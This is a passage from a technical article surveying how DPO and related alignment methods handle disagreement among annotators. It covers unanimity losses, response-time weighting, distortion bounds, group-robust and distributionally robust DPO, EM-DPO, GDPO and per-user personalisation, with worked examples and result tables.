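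For medium against short summaries, the average gap is $-0.33$ and the true variance is 3.56. DPO's approximation predicts that people choose medium 41.7 per cent of the time, the corrected one predicts 48.9 per cent, and the true figure is 50.3 per cent. The correction removes most of the error in the prediction, but that isn't enough to fix the ranking. Rearranging the corrected probability gives

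$$
\sigma(h)+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\sigma''(h)V-\tfrac12=\big(\sigma(h)-\tfrac12\big)\big(1-\alpha V\,\sigma(h)(1-\sigma(h))\big).
$$

Since $\sigma(h)(1-\sigma(h))$ is at most one quarter, the last bracket is positive whenever $\alpha V<4$, and the response with the higher implicit reward is then always the predicted majority choice. With $\alpha=1$ and the true variance, a 50.3 per cent majority for medium therefore still ranks medium first, and its margin rises from 0.013 to 0.11. When $\alpha$ is above about 1.1, the predicted majority choice can be the response with the lower implicit reward, but then several margins fit the same rate. Estimating $V$ from the policy's current margin also adds solutions. One of them ranks short above medium, but by 2.0 when the true gap is 0.33.

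The method did better in the paper's synthetic test, which arranged 40 prompts and 40 responses in a ring. Three types of annotator preferred responses 10 places before the prompt, at the same place as the prompt, or 10 places after it. The average reward was highest near the two outer positions, but DPO favoured the middle one. Corrected DPO already favoured the outer positions at $\alpha=1$, and larger values of $\alpha$ strengthened that preference.

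### Learning only from unanimous cases

A developer who can get one label from every type for every pair can recover the best policy exactly, at least with unlimited data. Suppose there are $N$ equally common types and keep only the pairs on which all $N$ labels agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta)=e^{\Delta}$, so

$$
\Pr(\text{all choose }y\mid\text{all agree})
=\frac{\prod_u\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\prod_u\sigma(\Delta_u)+\prod_u\sigma(-\Delta_u)}
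=\sigma\Big(\sum_u\Delta_u\Big)=\sigma(N\bar\Delta).
$$

Multiplying the odds adds the rewards, which is exactly what averaging the probabilities fails to do. The loss on a unanimous pair is therefore the DPO loss with the margin multiplied by $N$,

$$
-\log\sigma\Big(N\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big),
$$

and the loss on every other pair is zero. In the summary example, all three types choose medium over short in 2.5 per cent of cases, and all three choose short in 6.9 per cent. Short therefore wins 73 per cent of the unanimous cases, which is the rate that a gap of $3\times0.33$ implies. But the other 91 per cent of the comparisons go to waste, even though each one cost three labels.

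The disagreements look as if they should contain useful information, and Shirali and colleagues asked whether some other loss could use them. Their theorem says that none can under the following conditions:

- There are at least four types, all equally common, and each labels every pair.
- Each type's labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The loss is an average over the records, and the prompt and responses enter each record's loss only through $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
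- Minimising the loss recovers the best policy for the average reward as the data grow, whatever the types' rewards are.

In any such loss, the term for a record with disagreement must not depend on the policy. The proof needs four types. One is almost certain to choose $y$ and another is equally certain to choose $y'$, so every record contains a disagreement, and these two types cancel in the average. The other two are undecided, and varying their preferences shows that the slope of the loss must be zero for each pattern of disagreement.

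The theorem does not rule out other methods. A developer can train a reward model for each type of annotator, average the models' scores, relabel the pairs using the average, and then run DPO. This uses every label, but it requires training and storing a model for each type.

### A test with Llama 3

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimity loss on a language model by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on 160,800 response pairs from Anthropic's dialogues. They replaced the human labels with labels from three types of simulated annotator, whose rewards depended only on the combined length of prompt and response. One type preferred long texts, one short and one medium. The baseline was trained on one label per pair, from a randomly chosen type. The table shows how often each model ranked the responses in 17,104 test pairs in the same order as the average reward across types.

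| Training | Random single labels | Unanimous labels | Gain in each of five runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% | 1.0, 2.0, 6.4, 3.3, 8.7 |
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% | 2.9, 6.6, 6.1, 3.9, 1.9 |

The improvement appeared in every run, which is good evidence that the loss works as intended. But the test was easier than real use would be. For each pair, the researchers kept drawing new labels from all three types until the labels agreed, so they never had to discard a pair. Real annotators would not tolerate this much repeated labeling. At the agreement rate in the summary example, one usable pair would take about 32 labels on average. The theorem about disagreements also doesn't cover this experiment, because there were only three types.

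The choice between DPO and a reward model made a difference of about 22 points, much more than the choice of labels did. This agrees with the earlier evidence that implicit rewards rank responses less accurately than a separate reward model does.

### Timing the choice

Developers can learn more from annotators by recording how long they take to choose, as well as what they choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up as a random walk until it reaches $B$ or $-B$ and the person chooses. The walk's drift $v$ represents the person's reward gap between the two responses. The chance of choosing the first response is $\sigma(2Bv)$, so the choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model. A stronger preference also leads to a faster decision.

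In the divided population above, the quarter who strongly prefer $y'$ would on average decide in less than half the time the others take. A united population would not show this pattern, so decision times can distinguish the two populations even though choices alone cannot.

Echenique and colleagues prove that if $B$ is known, each response time $t$ can be given a weight $w_B(t)$ so that the average of $z\,w_B(t)$ is an unbiased estimate of the average drift. Here $z$ is $1$ or $-1$ depending on the choice. This holds for any mixture of preferences, with one anonymous choice per person. They estimate $B$ from the same data, mainly from the fastest responses. The method requires every annotator to have the same $B$, meaning that they are all equally cautious.

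The method was tested on 13,793 decisions in which 98 people chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The target was the average of preferences fitted to each person separately. With 5,000 anonymous decisions, the estimated direction had a cosine similarity to the target of about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 using choices alone. This reduced the angle between the estimate and the target from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6, in a problem with only two features.

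Nobody has shown that this works for comparing chatbot answers. Reading two long answers takes time regardless of how strongly someone prefers one of them, and some annotators take longer because they are more careful. The standard datasets also don't include response times, although recording them would take little effort.

### How much average utility is lost

Not being able to find the best response matters less if the one chosen is nearly as good. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, the highest average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the learned policy, in the worst case over populations. They put every person's utility between 0 and 1. A person chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$, where $\kappa$ sets how reliably people choose what they prefer.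 (They write $\beta$ for $\kappa$, which has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

Let

$$
D=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}.
$$

Even with unlimited labels, no method that gets only one label from each person can guarantee a distortion below $D$ when there are many responses. If people choose the worst possible response over the best in 1 per cent of comparisons, $\kappa$ is about 4.6 and $D$ is about 2.34.

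The proof uses an example with one valuable response among many. Suppose that about 10 per cent of people have a utility of 1 for response $a$ and 0 for everything else, while the rest have 0 for $a$ and 0.05 for everything else. With these shares and $\kappa=4.6$, annotators choose each response in any pair 50 per cent of the time. The labels therefore contain no information about which response is $a$, and a method can only guess. The average utility of $a$ is about 0.10 and that of any other response is about 0.045, a ratio of 2.3.

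Nash learning from human feedback reaches the bound exactly. It treats alignment as a game in which two players each choose a policy, and the player whose policy's responses win more comparisons wins. The equilibrium is a policy that no permitted rival beats more than half the time on average. Since the rivals include the policy with the highest average utility, the learned policy's average utility can't be too far below that maximum.

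| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | $D$ | $D$ |
| DPO and two-stage RLHF | More than $D$, at most $D^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ |

At $\kappa=4.6$, $D^2$ is 5.5. The exponential case arises when the dataset consists mostly of comparisons with a response $c$ that the reference policy almost never gives. The fitted rewards are then accurate for $c$ but inaccurate for two responses that are rarer in the dataset, $a$ and $b$. The KL limit keeps the policy away from $c$, so the policy must select between $a$ and $b$ using the inaccurate rewards. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of DPO and RLHF has no upper bound.

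These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires a dataset very unlike what the reference policy would produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the pairs come from the reference policy, which is closer to ordinary practice. The bound for Nash learning applies to the population as a whole, not to each group within it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the same guarantee to each group named in a list.

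### Which goal to choose

So far the standard of success has been average reward, but the examples also give reasons to use other rules. Here is the single response each rule would choose, with no KL penalty and all responses sampled equally often.

| Rule | Summaries | $y_1,y_2,y_3$ | Depends on how often alternatives appear | Depends on constants added to one type's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
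| Average reward | Short or long | $y_2$ | No | No |
| Borda count | Medium | $y_1$ | Yes | No |
| Nash learning | Medium | $y_2$ | No | No |
| Highest reward for the worst-off type | Medium | $y_3$ | No | Yes |

Shirali and colleagues call the choice of medium-length summaries "mediocrity promotion", but one could equally call it a compromise. The policy that maximizes the average reward writes a short or a long summary almost at random, so people of types A and B each get the length they dislike about half the time, and people of type C almost never get the length they want. Developers can also estimate the Borda count from anonymous labels, and it limits how much one person can affect the result.

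Another of the paper's examples shows a drawback of that limit. In it, 90 per cent of people slightly prefer a response that the other 10 per cent find offensive, with a reward of $-10$. The average reward rejects the response, but the Borda count accepts it. Nash learning would accept it too, since the response wins 56 per cent of its comparisons. However, Nash learning avoids the Borda count's dependence on the mix of alternatives.

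Shirali and colleagues offer a more formal argument for using the average. Comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to a constant, so a rule that computes a response's score from the types' rewards for that response should give the same ranking whatever the constants are. They prove that, under weak regularity conditions and with a rich enough set of responses, such a rule must be a weighted sum of the rewards plus a constant. Weighting all people equally then seems the natural choice.

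The rule of helping the worst-off type fails this test. In the summary example, adding 5 to all of B's and C's rewards changes no labels, but it makes A the worst-off type at every length, so the rule switches from medium to long.

The proof is sound, but it covers only rules that score each response on its own, so it does not show that only affine rules are well defined. According to a footnote in the paper, the Borda count passes the same consistency test but falls outside the theorem because it also uses the rewards of other responses. Nash learning falls outside it for the same reason, since it depends only on choice probabilities, which the constants cannot affect.

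The constants can also be fixed by an added assumption or a choice of baseline. Aouad and colleagues assume an option that is worth zero to everyone, and Gölz and colleagues assume a common scale from 0 to 1. A developer could measure each type's gain over the average reward it gets from the reference policy. Helping the worst-off type is then well defined, but this rule can be very cautious. With a uniform reference policy in the summary example, A's gain plus B's gain plus twice C's gain is always zero, so no policy can make all three types better off, and the rule would leave the reference policy unchanged.

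A harder problem for the average reward is that people's rewards may be on different scales. In the Bradley–Terry model, the strength of a preference depends on how consistently a person chooses. If two people have the same tastes but one is twice as attentive, that person's rewards may appear twice as large and so count twice as much in the average. Equal weights are fair only if everyone's choices are equally noisy. If the scale of each type's reward were as arbitrary as its additive constant, the same consistency test would rule out every weighted sum except one that gives all the weight to a single type.

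Echenique and colleagues cite the economists d'Aspremont and Gevers, who in 1977 traced Arrow's theorem on the impossibility of a fair voting rule to the assumption that utilities are not comparable between people. If some comparison is allowed, utilities can be averaged. Aouad and colleagues justify averaging with a 1955 theorem in which Harsanyi derived it from axioms about rational choice. In both cases, comparability between people is an assumption that pairwise labels cannot test.

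Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and say that a policymaker might reasonably give disadvantaged people more weight. Gölz and colleagues regard high average utility as necessary but not sufficient. Weighting or protecting particular people requires knowing which labels are theirs, which anonymous data do not record.

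## Methods that model annotator groups or individuals

Developers can do better than a single pooled reward if they know something about who gave each label. They may know only that certain labels came from the same person, or they may know that person's group or have a long record of one user's choices.

To compare several methods on one example, suppose annotators from two groups choose between $y_1$ and $y_2$. Group A gives 80 per cent of the labels and prefers $y_1$ 80 per cent of the time. Group B gives the other 20 per cent and prefers $y_1$ 30 per cent of the time. $y_1$ wins 70 per cent of the pooled comparisons, and DPO fits that rate.

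### Guessing each annotator's type

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that annotators fall into $K$ types and train one policy for each. Because the developer doesn't know the types in advance, their method, EM-DPO, uses the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm from statistics. It alternates between estimating each annotator's type from how well each policy predicts that person's choices and training the $K$ policies with DPO using those estimates.

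1. Start with $K$ copies of the reference policy and a rough grouping of the annotators.
2. Guess the types. Let $c_k$ be the current estimate of the share of annotators who belong to type $k$, and $P_k(i,j)$ the probability that policy $k$'s implicit rewards give to annotator $i$'s $j$-th choice. The probability that annotator $i$ is of type $k$ is then

$$
q_{ik}=\frac{c_k\prod_j P_k(i,j)}{\sum_{l} c_l\prod_j P_l(i,j)} .
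$$

3. Set each $c_k$ to the average of $q_{ik}$ over annotators.
4. Train every policy with DPO on all the pairs, where each of annotator $i$'s pairs has weight $q_{ik}$ for policy $k$.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator, and an annotator has made three choices. Policy 1 gives these choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and policy 2 gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The products are 0.336 and 0.120, so the annotator is of type 1 with probability 0.74. Each of the three pairs then has a weight of 0.74 in training policy 1 and 0.26 in training policy 2. More labels make the annotator's type more certain. If the annotator makes ten choices, and policy 1 gives each a probability of 0.7 while policy 2 gives each 0.5, the probability of type 1 is 0.97.

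The formula leaves out the probability that an annotator sees a given prompt, which cancels only if all types are equally likely to see it. That assumption is reasonable for hired annotators, but not for chatbot users who write their own prompts. The starting groups also matter, because if all $K$ policies were identical and every annotator had equal weights, each policy would receive the same training and the types would never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues start from clusters of similar annotators and acknowledge that a poor start can leave the algorithm stuck. Shirali and colleagues object that EM adds a lot of complexity without guaranteeing that it will find the right types.

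### Two options or three

With only one pairwise choice from each person, it may be impossible to identify the types of annotator. For example, half of a population might love formal writing, with rewards of 2 for a formal answer, 0 for a neutral one and $-2$ for a chatty one, while the other half has the opposite rewards. Their pooled choices could split evenly on every pair, just as they would in a population that doesn't care about formality.

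| Options shown | Nobody cares | Half love formality, half hate it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, neutral | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Formal, chatty | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Formal, neutral, chatty | 33%, 33%, 33% | 44%, 12%, 44% |

Every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both populations. With three options, the divided population mostly avoids the neutral answer, which reveals the division.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a pair of opposite tastes like this to prove that one pairwise choice per person cannot identify the distribution of tastes, however many people take part. They then apply an econometrics theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. It shows that one choice per person among three or more options is enough if rewards are linear in known features of the responses, the distribution of tastes does not have extremely heavy tails, the features vary freely around zero, and people's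 tastes are unrelated to the options they see. Nobody has a complete list of the features that matter in a chatbot's answers, so the theorem supports asking people to choose among three answers but does not guarantee that their choices will identify the distribution of tastes.

The paper describes pairwise comparisons as insufficient however large the dataset, but its proof covers only one comparison per person. A second comparison from the same person also distinguishes the two populations above. In the divided population, someone who has chosen formal over neutral will choose it again 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in the population where nobody cares. Recovering one person's entire reward function from pairs is much harder and takes at least as many varied pairs as the function has parameters.

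Disagreement is also hard to interpret when people must choose between two options, because those with no preference still have to pick one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether disagreement in pairwise data comes from lasting differences between people, from indifference hidden by the forced choice, or from both.

### How well EM-DPO works

The EM-DPO experiments used only simulated annotators, with Mistral 7B as the policy. In one test, annotators with three invented personality types chose phrases that suited them. Type 2 had exactly the opposite tastes to type 1, and each annotator made a single choice. The table shows accuracy on new choices, using the trained policy that best suited each type.

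| Training | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate DPO, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One DPO policy | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

The third option helped the two opposed types, as the theory predicts, but accuracy stayed far below the level reached when the types were known. When the types were unknown, type 3 did best with a single policy. Choosing the best of several policies for each type also gives EM-DPO a small advantage over a single policy, even if its guesses about the types are useless.

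The other test used survey answers from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate 1,500 people with 32 pairwise labels each. EM-DPO widened the average reward margin in all four countries, but its accuracy averaged 73.5 per cent against 73.0 for a single DPO policy. Accuracy rose in Britain and Pakistan and fell in Indonesia and Mexico. This is weak evidence that separate policies were worth the extra memory and training time. Memory use grows in proportion to $K$, and training time grows at least as fast. With four types and five rounds, a developer trains 20 policies. Each run took about 15 minutes on eight H100 processors.

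A developer who cannot tell which type a new user belongs to needs one policy for all users. Chidambaram and colleagues combine the types' policies into one by minimising the largest regret across types. A type's regret is the average reward it would get from its own best policy minus the average reward it gets from the shared one. The arbitrary constant in each type's reward cancels in the subtraction. The largest regret fell from 3.18 with ordinary DPO to 1.73 on the survey data, and from 4.14 to 3.44 on the personalities. The regrets are calculated from the trained policies' implicit rewards, so their accuracy depends on how well EM-DPO identified the types.

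Discrete types are a simplification, since tastes probably lie on a spectrum. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), MixDPO (unrelated to the curriculum method of the same name) instead learns a distribution of people's sensitivity to reward differences and averages its predictions over that distribution.

### Protecting the worst-off group

If each label comes with a group, such as the annotator's country, the developer doesn't need to guess. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train the policy to minimise the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

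$$
\min_\pi\;\max_g\;\mathcal{L}_g(\pi),
$$

where $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the average DPO loss on group $g$'s pairs. (They abbreviate the method to GRPO, but it has nothing to do with DeepSeek's algorithm.) Training gives each group a weight $\alpha_g$, and alternates between updating the weights and the policy. The weight update is

$$
\alpha_g\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\alpha_g\,e^{\eta\mathcal{L}_g}}{\sum_h\alpha_h\,e^{\eta\mathcal{L}_h}},
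$$

with step size $\eta$, and the policy then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_g\alpha_g\mathcal{L}_g$. In practice the algorithm uses one pair at a time and scales its loss up if the pair comes from a small group. The paper omits the minus sign from the loss in its algorithm, which would take weight away from the groups that need it.

In the example with groups A and B, ordinary DPO is equivalent to weighting the groups 0.80 and 0.20. The losses are 0.53 for A and 0.95 for B. With $\eta=1$, the products are $0.80\,e^{0.53}\approx1.35$ and $0.20\,e^{0.95}\approx0.52$, and dividing by their sum gives new weights of 0.72 and 0.28. The table shows the subsequent updates, with the policy completely refitted after each one.

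| Round | Weight of A | Weight of B | Fitted rate for $y_1$ | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.80 | 0.20 | 70% | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 66% | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 63% | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Limit | 0.40 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The losses are equal only because the policy has returned to the reference policy and favors neither $y_1$ nor $y_2$. When two groups have opposite preferences, protecting the worst-off group can produce a policy that satisfies neither.

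Ramesh and colleagues avoid much of this problem by adding the group's name to the prompt, so that the policy can answer each group differently. In the example, it could then fit 80 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B, with losses of 0.50 and 0.61. B's loss is still higher because B's members disagree more among themselves, and no further training can reduce it. Under this objective, training would keep moving weight to B and stop improving A once A's loss fell below 0.61. A high loss can therefore mean either that the policy fits a group poorly or that the group's preferences are hard to predict.

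In synthetic tests, the method reduced the highest group loss even when the groups had equal numbers of labels, a case where giving more weight to small groups has no effect. The language model test used Gemma-2B and answers to the GlobalOpinionQA survey from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Averaged over five runs, the robust version of IPO had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary IPO. It moved weight towards the two groups that the model predicted worst before preference training. The preference pairs were built from real people's survey answers, with a country's most popular answer as the preferred response and another answer picked at random as the rejected one. The data therefore contained no disagreement within a country, and nobody compared two chatbot answers.

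The method takes little more compute than DPO because it adds only one number per group. It needs a group label for every pair and, once the policy is in use, for every user. Ramesh and colleagues say that the method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult, and that it can lower average performance.

### Robustness without group labels

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, need no group labels. They choose the policy that does best on the worst distribution of data within a certain distance of the training set,

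$$
\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\,D(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\theta)\big],
$$

where $\hat P$ is the training data, $\ell$ the DPO loss on one record and $\rho$ the largest shift to guard against. This covers a change in who the users are even if nobody recorded who the annotators were.

The two versions, KLDPO and WDPO, measure distance differently. KLDPO uses the KL divergence, so the worst case keeps the same records but changes how often each occurs. In practice, KLDPO weights each record in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the record's loss, and a smaller $\tau$ concentrates training on the records with the highest loss. WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far records would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Its approximation adds a penalty to the DPO loss if small changes in the records would change the loss a lot.

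A short calculation shows what KLDPO does with disagreement. Suppose annotators compare one pair many times, with log-odds $L$ in favour of $y_1$, and the policy's current margin is $u$. A label for $y_2$ has a loss exactly $u$ higher than a label for $y_1$, so its weight is $e^{u/\tau}$ times as large. The weighted labels then have log-odds of $L-u/\tau$, and training settles when this equals $u$, at

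$$
u=\frac{L}{1+1/\tau}.
$$

At $\tau=1$ the margin is half what DPO would fit. For the two groups in the example, the fitted rate for $y_1$ falls from 70 to 60 per cent. At $\tau=0.1$ it falls to 52 per cent, so the policy hardly reflects the majority's preference.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues tested the methods with simulated preferences. They trained GPT-2 on labels that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then evaluated it on preferences that shifted towards anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got much worse as the preferences moved away, while both robust versions stayed fairly stable. In a larger test, a reward model supplied the labels for Llama 3.1 8B. KLDPO with $\tau=0.01$ scored 75 per cent on following instructions, against 62 for DPO, but its score on multistep reasoning fell from 44 to 36 per cent. These benchmarks don't measure a change in people's preferences.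 Each training pair also joined the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten responses, so the pairs contained little disagreement and the test did not show what such a small $\tau$ does when people's preferences conflict.

The robust policy's proven error bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ in the number of labels, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels instead of 4. It is not known whether a better analysis would close the gap. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the choice of distance determines which shifts the policy is protected from, and that this protection can reduce average utility.

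*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) considers the worst case only over the preference labels. It treats the prompts and responses as reliable, on the grounds that more data will resolve uncertainty about those but not about what people prefer. *TPO* (2026) instead guards against shifts in groups, prompts and preferences together.

### When disagreement is treated as error

Other methods assume that minority labels are mistakes. As Xu, Vemuri and colleagues describe it, the noise-robust DPO of Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) assumes that a known fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is corrupted. If the corruption flips labels at random, a developer can correct for it with the loss

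$$
\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon},
$$

where $\ell(y_l,y_w)$ is the DPO loss with the label reversed. Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the clean label. It costs almost nothing, but the developer has to know $\varepsilon$.

Noise-robust DPO and KLDPO, given the same labels, shift the rates they fit for groups A and B in opposite directions.

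| Method | Treatment of the 30% of labels for $y_2$ | Fitted rate for $y_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-robust DPO, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Assumes one label in ten is a mistake | 75% |
| DPO | Takes them at face value | 70% |
| KLDPO, $\tau=1$ | Allows for more such people among users | 60% |
| Worst-group DPO, group not in the prompt | Equalises the groups' losses | 50% |
| Separate policy for each group | Fits each group's own rate | 80% for A, 30% for B |

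Noise-robust DPO is the right choice if the labels for $y_2$ are mistakes, but if they come from people with different tastes, it overrides those people's preferences more than DPO does. The pooled labels don't show which is true, although repeated labels from the same annotators could help.

### Reproducing a spread of opinion

A developer may want one model whose answers vary as a population's opinions do, for example to simulate a survey. DPO is badly suited to this. Suppose 84 per cent of people support a policy, 13 per cent oppose it, and everyone prefers the response that expresses their own view. At $\beta=0.1$, the best DPO policy multiplies the odds of the supporting response by more than 100 million, so the model would almost never express opposition.

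Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, propose group distributional preference optimization (GDPO), which splits the answer into two steps. The model first predicts a belief $b$, such as "strongly agree", and then writes a response that expresses it:

$$
\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_b \pi_\theta(b\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x,b).
$$

The loss has a calibration part and a preference part, one for each step. The calibration part penalises the divergence between the predicted beliefs and the group's actual distribution, and trains the model to write out the belief. The preference part is the DPO loss with the belief added to the prompt. A supporter's preference affects only what the model writes after "support", so people who disagree no longer push the same probabilities in opposite directions. *A-IPO* (2025) notes that the preference part is ordinary DPO when only one belief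 is possible.

GDPO requires a belief label for each response and a target distribution of beliefs for each prompt. Yao and colleagues took real opinions from GlobalOpinionQA for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, and used GPT-3.5 to write synthetic dialogues expressing them. A second test used real film reviews by Amazon users, with the star rating as the belief. They report that DPO widened the gap between the model's beliefs and the target on GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B, both small and old models, while GDPO narrowed it.

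They also point out that DPO's reward margins for minority preferences were negative and kept falling. Any model that correctly predicts a majority must give the minority's choice a lower reward, so negative margins alone aren't a fault. The harm comes when a modest difference in reward leads the policy to give the majority's answer almost every time. GDPO corrects this across many samples, but each user still sees one answer, and someone asking for advice may not want an opinion drawn at random from the population.

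### Learning one user's preferences

A policy can adapt to individuals by taking a learned representation of the user as input. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) describes systems that give each user an embedding, a list of numbers learned from that person's history. Users with similar tastes get similar embeddings. To apply this to DPO, the developer replaces $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ with $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,e_u)$, where $e_u$ is user $u$'s embedding, and trains the policy and the embeddings together on records that identify the user. For a new user, the developer can freeze the policy and fit only $e_u$.

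Alternatively, each user can have an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared model. For a million users of a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number, storage is about 8 gigabytes for embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, 20 terabytes for adapters of 10 million parameters each, and 14 petabytes for separate copies of the model. A system can also put the user's past choices in the prompt, without any training, but Gârbacea notes that long histories must then be summarised, and that prompts change a model's surface behaviour more easily than its reasoning.

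All of these methods need labels from the user, and people will not answer many questions. In *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to learn as much as possible from each question. Their method, MPG-DPO, is a form of online DPO in which an inexpensive automatic grader scores the compared responses on correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning.

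Suppose the only scores are for accuracy and clarity. A user once chose an answer that was 0.3 more accurate but 0.1 less clear, and later chose one that was 0.2 clearer but 0.1 less accurate. If the user weighs the two qualities consistently, a point of clarity is worth between half a point and three points of accuracy. The user must therefore prefer a new answer that gains 0.4 in accuracy and loses 0.1 in clarity, so there is no need to ask them. If it gained only 0.2 in accuracy, the user might choose either answer, so asking is worthwhile.

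In each round, the current policy generates eight responses to a prompt. A simple regression predicts their scores, and the method discards any response that another one confidently beats under every weighting consistent with the user's past choices. From the rest, it picks the pair on which those weightings disagree most, asks the user which response they prefer, and makes a DPO update. Zhang and colleagues prove that, out of $T$ questions, all but about $\log^2 T$ compare two responses that are both worth considering. The proof assumes that scores are linear in known features and that every inferior response has a clearly better alternative among the eight. It covers only the choice of questions and doesn't guarantee a better policy.

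With the same number of questions, MPG-DPO beat ordinary online DPO for three 7-billion-parameter models.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2: online DPO | AlpacaEval 2: MPG-DPO | Arena-Hard: online DPO | Arena-Hard: MPG-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 59.0% | 60.7% | 54.7% | 56.0% |
| Mistral | 56.8% | 58.3% | 53.4% | 54.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 56.5% | 57.7% | 53.1% | 54.2% |

The gains are small but much larger than the variation between runs. Replacing the learned trade-offs with a fixed rule lowered Qwen's AlpacaEval score to 59.2 per cent, so most of the gain came from the user's past choices.

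The "user" was a language model, Kimi-K3, which also wrote the rubrics for the five scores, and this probably made the scores unusually relevant to its choices. In a separate test of personalisation, three other language models each acted as the user and then judged the resulting policies. MPG-DPO beat online DPO by 0.6 to 1.6 points, though with one of the three models its lead over the best competing method was within the noise. A more direct test of personalisation would be whether each user prefers the policy trained on its own choices to one trained on another user's.

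### Whether every user should have a separate policy

Gârbacea argues that a pooled model is built for an average user who may not exist. If 60 per cent of people prefer direct answers and 40 per cent want caveats, training on everyone produces a direct model. The problem grows with the number of such choices. With three independent choices, each split 60 to 40, only 22 per cent of people are in the majority on all three. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent from personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of personal writing and prediction tasks, and claims that people with unusual tastes can benefit without any loss to the majority.

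That last claim depends on having enough data. Suppose a person's chance of preferring $y_1$ differs from the population's by 10 percentage points. An estimate from $n$ of that person's labels on similar questions has a typical error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which falls below 10 points only after 25 labels. Until then, the pooled estimate is better, even though it doesn't match anyone exactly. This favours a shared policy with a small personal part over a separate policy for each person, because everyone's labels then help the policy learn the preferences they share.

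More data would not remove the other objections. Gârbacea accepts that personalised models could create filter bubbles, lock people into their present values or manipulate them, and proposes to personalise only within safety limits that apply to everyone. Personalising style and level of detail is easy to justify, since an expert and a beginner can reasonably want different explanations of the same fact. The case for changing the facts a model states to suit a user's preferences is much weaker.

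## How preferences change over time, and which ones to follow

The methods so far assume that it doesn't matter when somebody gave a label. Suppose $y_1$ wins 70 per cent of its comparisons with $y_2$ in January and 55 per cent in June. People may have changed their minds. The June annotators may have been careless, since the rate falls from 70 to 55 per cent if three quarters of the labels become coin flips. The pool of annotators may have changed. With groups A and B from the last section, moving from an 80/20 split to an even one gives exactly 55 per cent, even if nobody changes their mind. Or $y_1$ may have become out of date, for example because it names a minister who left office in March.

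The DPO loss cannot distinguish these cases because the data it uses doesn't record who made each comparison or when. Asking the same people to compare the same pair again would help tell them apart.

| What happened | Pattern when the same people answer again | Reasonable treatment of the old labels |
|---|---|---|
| People changed their minds | Steady answers, then steady opposite answers | Depends on why they changed |
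| People answer inconsistently | Switches in both directions, with no trend | Keep them and average |
| The pool of annotators changed | Each returning person answers as before | Reweight to match the intended users |
| Facts or norms changed | Most people switch, but only on the affected prompts | Replace the labels on those prompts |

### Asking the same question twice

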